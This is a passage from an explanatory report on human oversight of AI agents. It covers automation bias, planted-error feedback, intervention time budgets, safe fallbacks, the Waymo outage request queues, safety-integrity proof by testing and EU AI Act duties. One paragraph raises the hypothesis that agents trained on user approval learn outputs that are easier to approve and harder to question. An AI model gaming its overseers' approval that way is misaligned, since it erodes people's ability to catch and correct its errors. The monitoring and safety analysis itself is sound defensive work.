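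Some experimental evidence suggests that visible failures help people resolve an agent's silent defects, but the effect may fade quickly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across the whole experiment, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). A general reminder that the agent makes mistakes therefore seems unlikely to have a lasting effect.

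A cue attached to the doubtful case is more promising, especially if it includes the relevant evidence. Participants who produced evidence of a defect recognised it in 30 of 35 cases, though they may also have been more skilled. For the gym's billing code, such a cue could be "charge 54 dollars, refund 54 dollars, balance 54 dollars", which is much more specific than a novelty alarm.

Feedback on missed errors may help operators more than warnings do. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but they checked for the right risks more often and interpreted the evidence better. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the tasks.

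A shop can give this feedback only if it knows which errors its employees missed, and it may never discover many of them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and recording whether the operator catches them. If an employee catches 12 of 30 planted errors, her catch rate is probably between about 25% and 58%, so a useful estimate requires many planted errors. The errors must also resemble real ones, and the shop has to make sure the false refunds aren't paid. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge employees' performance.

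Planted errors also keep operators involved during long periods without real failures. Breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI can do the same. An employee who calculates some refunds herself each week stays familiar with the shop's rules and may notice sooner when the agent breaks one. However, the agent then saves the shop less labour.

A more direct remedy for automation bias is to have operators record their own answer before they see the agent's, so that the agent's answer can't influence theirs. In the refund example, the employee would read the order and write down the amount due before seeing the agent's figure. A difference between the two figures would serve as an alarm, even on familiar inputs. But judging first means repeating part of the agent's work, which is practical for a single sum but impractical for a trajectory of 100 steps. A shop could reserve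 it for expensive refunds, and a hydrogen operator could record what an independent heat sensor shows before reading the agent's explanation of an odd pressure pattern. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI, so a company might have to require such steps.

Dratsch suggested other measures in an interview with the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Systems could show the probability of each output, training could explain how the system reasons, and employers could make sure users feel accountable for their own decisions. Showing probabilities is risky for agents whose confidence poorly predicts their errors, because a high figure beside a wrong refund would probably make automation bias worse.

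### Whether agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell and colleagues, building on Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation" from 1983, argue that overseeing a system makes people worse at overseeing it. An operator needs skill in the task and an up-to-date understanding of what the system is doing. The more work the system takes over, the less she practises the skill and the less closely she follows events. Yet she still has to intervene in rare and difficult cases, for which she is least prepared.

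The paper also describes a potential feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on whether users approve of the results. A tired overseer may approve a fluent summary without checking it, and if developers count her approval as success, later systems may learn to produce summaries that are easier to approve and harder to question. This is a hypothesis, and the paper presents no experiment that demonstrates the whole loop.

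One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and its overseer has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. *Looks Fine to Me* offers some support for both sides. Participants improved considerably after one round of feedback, so people can learn to oversee agents better. But regular users of agents were no better at finding silent defects than other participants, which suggests that experience without feedback teaches people little. They were no worse either, so the study found no sign that using agents erodes this ability. However, a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect, and a single session can't show what happens over years.

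Better explanations and records may not solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that they will, but point out that no interface can compensate for an operator who is exhausted or lacks the necessary expertise. Participants also recognised as many wrong answers with the old Magentic-UI display as with the new one.

People may also be shifting their oversight to before the agent starts work, instead of giving it up. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom watched their agents, but they put considerable effort into instructions, restrictions and plans beforehand. One still read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Such preparation can prevent many errors without anyone staying alert for hours. It is less useful in situations nobody planned for, which are the ones a novelty alarm is meant to catch.

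Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that better-aligned agents will make close oversight unnecessary. They answer that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that current safety frameworks and regulations require oversight. However, weaker oversight does not necessarily cause more harm, even when agents are imperfect. Suppose an agent fails on 5% of tasks and an alert operator catches 90% of the failures, leaving uncaught failures on 0.5% of tasks. If a better agent fails on 0.1% of tasks and its bored operator catches nothing, only 0.1% of tasks have uncaught failures. The better agent does more harm overall only if each of its uncaught failures is more than five times as harmful as the first agent's.

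## Limits in high-risk domains: time, fallback and proof

An uncaught failure by the refund agent usually costs the shop the price of a water bottle. Where failures can injure people or cause large losses, monitoring must meet three more conditions. The intervention must come before the harm, a safe fallback must be available, and someone must show that the whole system fails rarely enough.

### The time budget

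An intervention prevents harm only if

*t*(alarm) + *t*(explanation) + *t*(decision) + *t*(fallback) < *t*(hazard).

The left side is the total time needed for the detector to raise an alarm, the transparency layer to produce its report, the operator to decide, and the fallback to take effect. The right side is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and the harm.

For the hydrogen agent, the right side can be very small. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations above about 4%. If it leaks at *q* cubic metres per second into a closed, well-mixed space of volume *V*, it reaches 4% after

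*t* = −(*V*/*q*) ln(1 − 0.04) ≈ 0.041*V*/*q*.

A leak of 10 grams per second is about 0.12 cubic metres per second at room temperature, which would bring a 100-cubic-metre compartment to 4% in about 34 seconds. Ventilation would slow this, but gas close to the leak can burn almost immediately.

If the pressure sensor gives one reading per second, a CUSUM takes about ten seconds to detect a shift of one standard deviation. If the agent's reasoning takes three seconds to appear and the valve takes five seconds to close, the operator has 16 seconds to notice the alarm, read the report and decide. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people using the improved display took 230 seconds on average to identify a web agent's wrong answer. The tasks differ, but the hydrogen operator would have to be about 14 times as fast.

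Because a person has to analyse each alarm, Flehmig and colleagues restrict their design to decisions that do not have to be made in real time. They recommend it for uses in healthcare and the process industry that allow time to deliberate. Their hydrogen example fits this restriction only if the odd pressure pattern is an early sign of a fault, such as a seal wearing out over several hours. If hydrogen is already escaping, a fixed rule should close the valve at once, and the operator can then decide whether refuelling may resume.

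A medical recommendation can often wait. If an agent suggests a new dose of blood-pressure medicine for a stable patient, nothing changes until her doctor signs the prescription, so he can take a day to check her records. The time budget is then easy to meet, and the outcome depends on whether he recognises a bad suggestion. But the same hospital may use another agent to spot strokes, where an hour's delay does harm. The restriction therefore has to apply to individual decisions, not whole industries.

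Digital harm can also happen too fast for a human to decide how to respond. Srikumar and Nguyen report that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Since nobody can undo a disclosure, only a check before the agent acted could have prevented the harm.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 framework for robots and other physical systems, recommends specifying a response, a deadline and a responsible person or system for each monitored condition. Developers who do this learn before deployment which alarms leave an operator no time to respond.

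### Alarms that come too late or cost too much

Even an early alarm is useless if no available action can still save the task. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens to simulated robot arms. They saved the state of each run at regular checkpoints, then restarted the run many times from each checkpoint. The robot either continued directly or first carried out a scripted recovery, in which it paused, released its grip if necessary and drew back.

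One robot model failed in 66 runs on a set of altered manipulation tasks. Only 14 of these runs had a checkpoint from which continuing had an estimated success chance of at least 50%. Adding a scripted recovery raised that number to 34. In the other 32, even a perfect alarm could have done little except make the robot start again. The recovery script also lowered the chance of success in some other conditions, so developers have to test a fallback as carefully as they test the detector.

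The researchers also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if its only response is to stop and reset. In simplified form, with *p* as the share of runs that fail, the break-even false-alarm rate is

*f** = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (saving per failure caught ÷ cost per false alarm).

Suppose 10% of runs fail, catching a failure saves as much time as 0.3 resets take, and a false alarm wastes as much as 1.2 resets take, including the repeated work. The break-even false-alarm rate is then the ratio of failed to successful runs (0.111) times the ratio of time saved to time wasted (0.25), or 2.8%. In the experiments, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0–3.3%. A real monitor tuned for a false-alarm rate of 5% increased the time per completed task compared with never intervening.

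This cost model counts only time and resets. If each failure caught also prevented damage worth 100 resets, the formula would give a break-even rate above 100%, so stopping at any suspicion would be worthwhile. High-risk domains are often like this, provided that stopping prevents the damage.

### What a safe fallback requires

Engineers often use a simplex architecture for controllers they can't fully verify. The unverified but capable controller, here the agent, normally runs the system. A much simpler controller, which engineers can analyse and test thoroughly, is the fallback. A switch hands control to it when a monitor raises an alarm or when the system is about to leave the region where the simple controller can still keep it safe. If the simple controller and the switch work, safety doesn't depend on the agent being right.

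The arrangement requires a safe state in which the system can remain. A parked car can stay where it is, but a hovering drone will run out of battery. Before payment, the refund agent can safely do nothing and pass the request to an employee, but after payment there may be no safe state.

The system must also be able to reach the safe state in time. A vehicle that travels at speed *v*, reacts after a delay *t* and brakes at a rate *a* needs a distance of

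*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 25.5 metres to stop if there is a delay of 0.2 seconds before braking, and 67.5 metres if the delay is three seconds. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that act on images and instructions, warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent.

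Some detectors are fast enough to keep this delay short. *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector for robot arms, takes about 0.18 seconds per check on a data-centre processor. *RoboMonitor* (2026) takes about as long and triggers predefined recoveries. In 40 trials on a real reel-packing robot, it detected 15 of 18 failures and triggered no unnecessary recoveries. The robot recovered from 13 of the failures. Such a system could be useful in a factory, but because it left five of the 18 failures uncorrected, it would not be adequate as the only safeguard against injury.

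A fallback also has to work in the conditions that triggered the alarm. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is no longer allowed to carry a mug into a restricted area. Setting the mug down is safe only if there is a suitable surface within reach. The survey adds that one fault in a sensor, a model or a clock can cause both the monitor and the fallback to fail. If the hydrogen agent and the shut-off rule both rely on the same pressure sensor and its reading is stuck, neither will react to a leak.

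Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, include the fallback in their definition of autonomy. At their second-highest level, the agent handles a whole task and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. They see the risk in this handoff. At the highest level, the system itself must move to a "defined and tested safe state" as far as possible. Their example of this level is card-fraud software that approves or declines a payment within milliseconds. The two-layer design also relies on a handoff to a person, but the monitor triggers it instead of the agent.

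### A drone that keeps its options open

A system can sometimes gain time for a slow decision by changing how it behaves while it waits. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea in a system called AESOP, which resembles the two-layer design but replaces the operator with a language model. In the main simulation, a delivery drone flies towards a landing site and can divert to a car park or an open field.

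1. A fast detector turns a description of the scene into an embedding and compares it with those from earlier normal flights. If nothing in the record is similar enough, it raises an alarm.
2. The alarm starts a slower language model, which reasons about whether the anomaly is dangerous. It then tells the drone to continue or to fly to one of the alternatives.
3. Throughout the flight, a planner calculates a path to the landing site and a path to each alternative. The paths to the alternatives must coincide for the first *K* steps, where *K* is the longest time the language model may take.

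After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part of these paths so that it can still reach any of the alternatives when the answer arrives. This usually slows the drone down. The researchers prove that it will reach the chosen alternative within a fixed time if a safe plan exists at the start, the drone moves as its model predicts and the answer arrives within *K* steps.

In 500 simulated scenarios, a planner that started to plan a recovery only after the danger was known reached the chosen alternative 15% of the time. A second planner, which prepared recovery paths but ignored the language model's delay, reached it 23% of the time, and AESOP reached it every time.

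These percentages measure how often the drone reached the place the language model chose, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test with written descriptions of unusual situations for an air taxi, GPT-4 intervened in 89% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The simulation allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to answer, but in tests with the drone's hardware, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. These models are old, and newer ones may be faster or more accurate. But any model that reasons at length will need a large *K*, and the researchers leave open what the robot should do if the answer comes late.

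The fast detector, as novelty detectors often do, raised false alarms when inputs were new but harmless. One version compared images directly, and when it had no record of a simulated driving route, its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% because it flagged harmless differences in scenery.

Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) went further in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* by moving the slow reasoning to before the alarm. During normal flight, their system FORTRESS uses one model to find possible landing places and another to list kinds of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature". These queries took between 4 and 16 seconds on the drone. After an alarm, the system only has to check places against the stored dangers, which took 0.01 seconds per check, and plan a path, which took 1.3 seconds on average.

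Preparation helps only with dangers that resemble those on the list. The system distinguished dangerous from safe descriptions with 90% balanced accuracy on data from a walking robot, but this fell to 66% with a different embedding model. People still had to write the general fallback strategies, such as landing on an empty flat roof. The researchers claim only to prevent failures and leave recovery from failures already under way to future work.

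A hydrogen terminal could use both ideas. Engineers could decide in advance which valves to close for each kind of leak, and the agent could reduce the flow after a novelty alarm while the operator reads the report. Each false alarm would still slow refuelling, but it would delay the port much less than a complete stop.

### When every vehicle asks at once

Planning for the average workload is not enough if one event can trigger many alarms. A fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic lights went dark across the city. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

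Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but acknowledged that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests led to delays and added to the congestion.

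An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a queue can grow. If 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, there is almost no wait. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits five minutes. This delay can occur even if the employees work as quickly and accurately as before and every car's request is justified.

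A car that stops at a junction to wait is unlikely to hit anyone, but it is not in a safe state for other people if it blocks the way. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) describes text messages in which the mayor told Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Waymo suspended its service at about 6 p.m.

Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo then changed its software so that the cars would cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised better emergency procedures. Sending fewer requests to remote staff shortens the queues, but it also means that humans check fewer cases where the software is uncertain. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called instead for rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

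Waymo has had further trouble during unusual events. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) covers the mayor's call for statewide standards after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service there again in November 2026 because cars had got stuck on flooded streets. These events may have had different causes from the power cut, but all three affected many cars at once. A company that uses the two-layer design would face the same risk, because a storm or a software update can make many agents' inputs unfamiliar at once.

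### How many trials proof takes

After the power cut, Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Safety engineers usually begin such a proof by stating how rare failures must be. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shut-off, each level limits the average probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts often or continuously, each level limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

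| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Trials without failure | Dangerous failures per hour | Operation without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

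The standard sets the two ranges. The other two columns show how much testing without a single failure it takes to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the upper end of the range. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still compatible with a perfect record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

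Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* and the requirement to about 4,700 trials. AESOP's perfect record in 500 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, even for similar scenarios.

Monitors for agents are far from meeting the higher SIL levels. If the alarm, the explanation and the operator in the two-layer design each worked 97% of the time, about 9% of failures would get through, which is barely within the range for SIL 1. The standard also has requirements for how engineers design and check a system, so a low failure rate alone would not be enough for the rating.

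Large fleets make long tests more practical, since 340 identical machines can accumulate 340 years of operation in one year. But that operating time is valid evidence only for the system tested. Hsu and colleagues propose cancelling or narrowing any claim about an agent's reliability when it gets a new model, new tools, wider access rights or weaker controls, so an agent whose supplier updates the model every few months may never complete a long test.

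### Why novel situations undermine the proof

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are representative, meaning that they come from the same mix of situations as real operation. Novel situations are by definition missing from the trials. Suppose a share *u* of operation consists of such situations and the agent fails in a share *p*ₙ of them. After *n* perfect trials on familiar situations, the bound on the overall failure rate is

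(1 − *u*) × 3/*n* + *u* × *p*ₙ.

With 3,000 trials, 1% novel situations and a 30% failure rate in those situations, this is about 0.4%, four times the 0.1% that the trials seem to show. More trials in familiar situations reduce only the first term.

A developer can estimate *u* with the Good–Turing formula, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It divides the number of kinds of situation that occurred exactly once by the number of trials. If 60 kinds of refund request appeared only once in 3,000 conversations, about 2% of future requests will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate depends on how the developer defines a kind, and it fails if the world changes, such as when a product is recalled. The formula does not estimate *p*ₙ, which a developer can learn only by inventing unusual cases or waiting for real ones.

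Valentin and colleagues explain that tests are only one part of verification under aviation's software standard, because testing cannot show that errors are absent. Engineers also specify and analyse each component, but they can't trace a neural network's behaviour to a written specification in the same way.

A fallback can reduce the number of trials needed to show that a system is safe. Suppose the agent fails in 1 of 100 tasks, and the monitor and fallback together miss 1 in 1,000 of those failures. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 1 task in 100,000 ends in harm. Showing this directly would take about 300,000 trials. Testing the parts separately takes about 300 trials for the agent and 3,000 for the monitor and fallback, although those 3,000 must be realistic agent failures.

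This reduction depends on the agent and the fallback failing independently. If 5% of the agent's failures come from a faulty sensor that also disables the fallback, the rate of harm rises to about 1 in 2,000. As a fallback, a simple controller with its own sensor therefore supports a more convincing proof of safety than a second language model that reads the same data as the agent.

### What laws and standards require

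The EU AI Act puts several duties on companies that provide or use high-risk AI systems. Flehmig and colleagues expect this category to include agents in safety-critical uses such as hydrogen refuelling.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, recognise anomalies, resist automation bias, override it and bring it to a safe stop |
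| 15 | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life; backup or fail-safe plans are one way to provide robustness |
| 26 | Company that uses the system | Assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, monitor its operation, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after it goes on the market |

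These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery.

None of the four articles prescribes an OOD detector, an explanation method or a maximum failure rate. A company could probably use the two-layer design to help it comply, but it would still have to show that its operators can oversee the agent effectively. If a hazard develops in 34 seconds, a company with a stop button and a trained employee may satisfy the wording of Article 14 and still not prevent any accident.

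Technical standards are more specific but less complete. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class, the second needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified adequate methods for the third. Flehmig and colleagues read the report as placing highly autonomous systems in a category for which current methods are insufficient. The report gives only guidance, and ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, to add requirements.

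The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for AI that assists people or works with them. According to Valentin and colleagues, it calls for monitoring a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation. Input monitoring starts from the operational design domain, which can include limits on place and time of day under the EASA definition quoted by Dario and colleagues. Researchers have made the most progress on monitoring inputs and outputs. Valentin and colleagues describe monitoring of the internal representation as a critical gap, which their runway monitor only begins to fill.

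Hsu and colleagues report that US federal agencies issued new rules for banks on managing model risk in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI. Each bank therefore has to decide for itself what counts as adequate evidence for these systems.

### The cost of logging and review

Every form of evidence in this section requires records, which cost money to keep. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, fetch their credit histories and flag legal risks. Storing and processing logs of every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would become impractical. Even if the bank were willing to pay, it might not get all the data, because different companies hold different parts of it.

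Human review can cost more than computing. Suppose the bank's agents handle 10,000 new clients a day, the monitor flags 5% of them, and each review takes ten minutes. The 500 reviews take about 83 hours, or the full working day of more than ten people. Each reviewer also needs the expertise to tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one. Srikumar and Nguyen draw a warning from cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout.

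As a model for cheaper logging, they cite network engineers who record only one packet in 1,000. Sampling works well for measuring how common a problem is, but it cannot be relied on to stop a particular failure. A monitor that checked one agent action in 1,000 would almost certainly miss the single call that sends money to the wrong account. The bank would need to record every high-risk action and check it before it runs, but could save money by sampling the rest.

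Proof also requires review time, because a trial counts as free of failure only if someone has checked the outcome. Reviewing 3,000 trials at ten minutes each takes 500 hours of expert work. If reviewers miss silent errors, as people often do, the failure-free record will be wrong.
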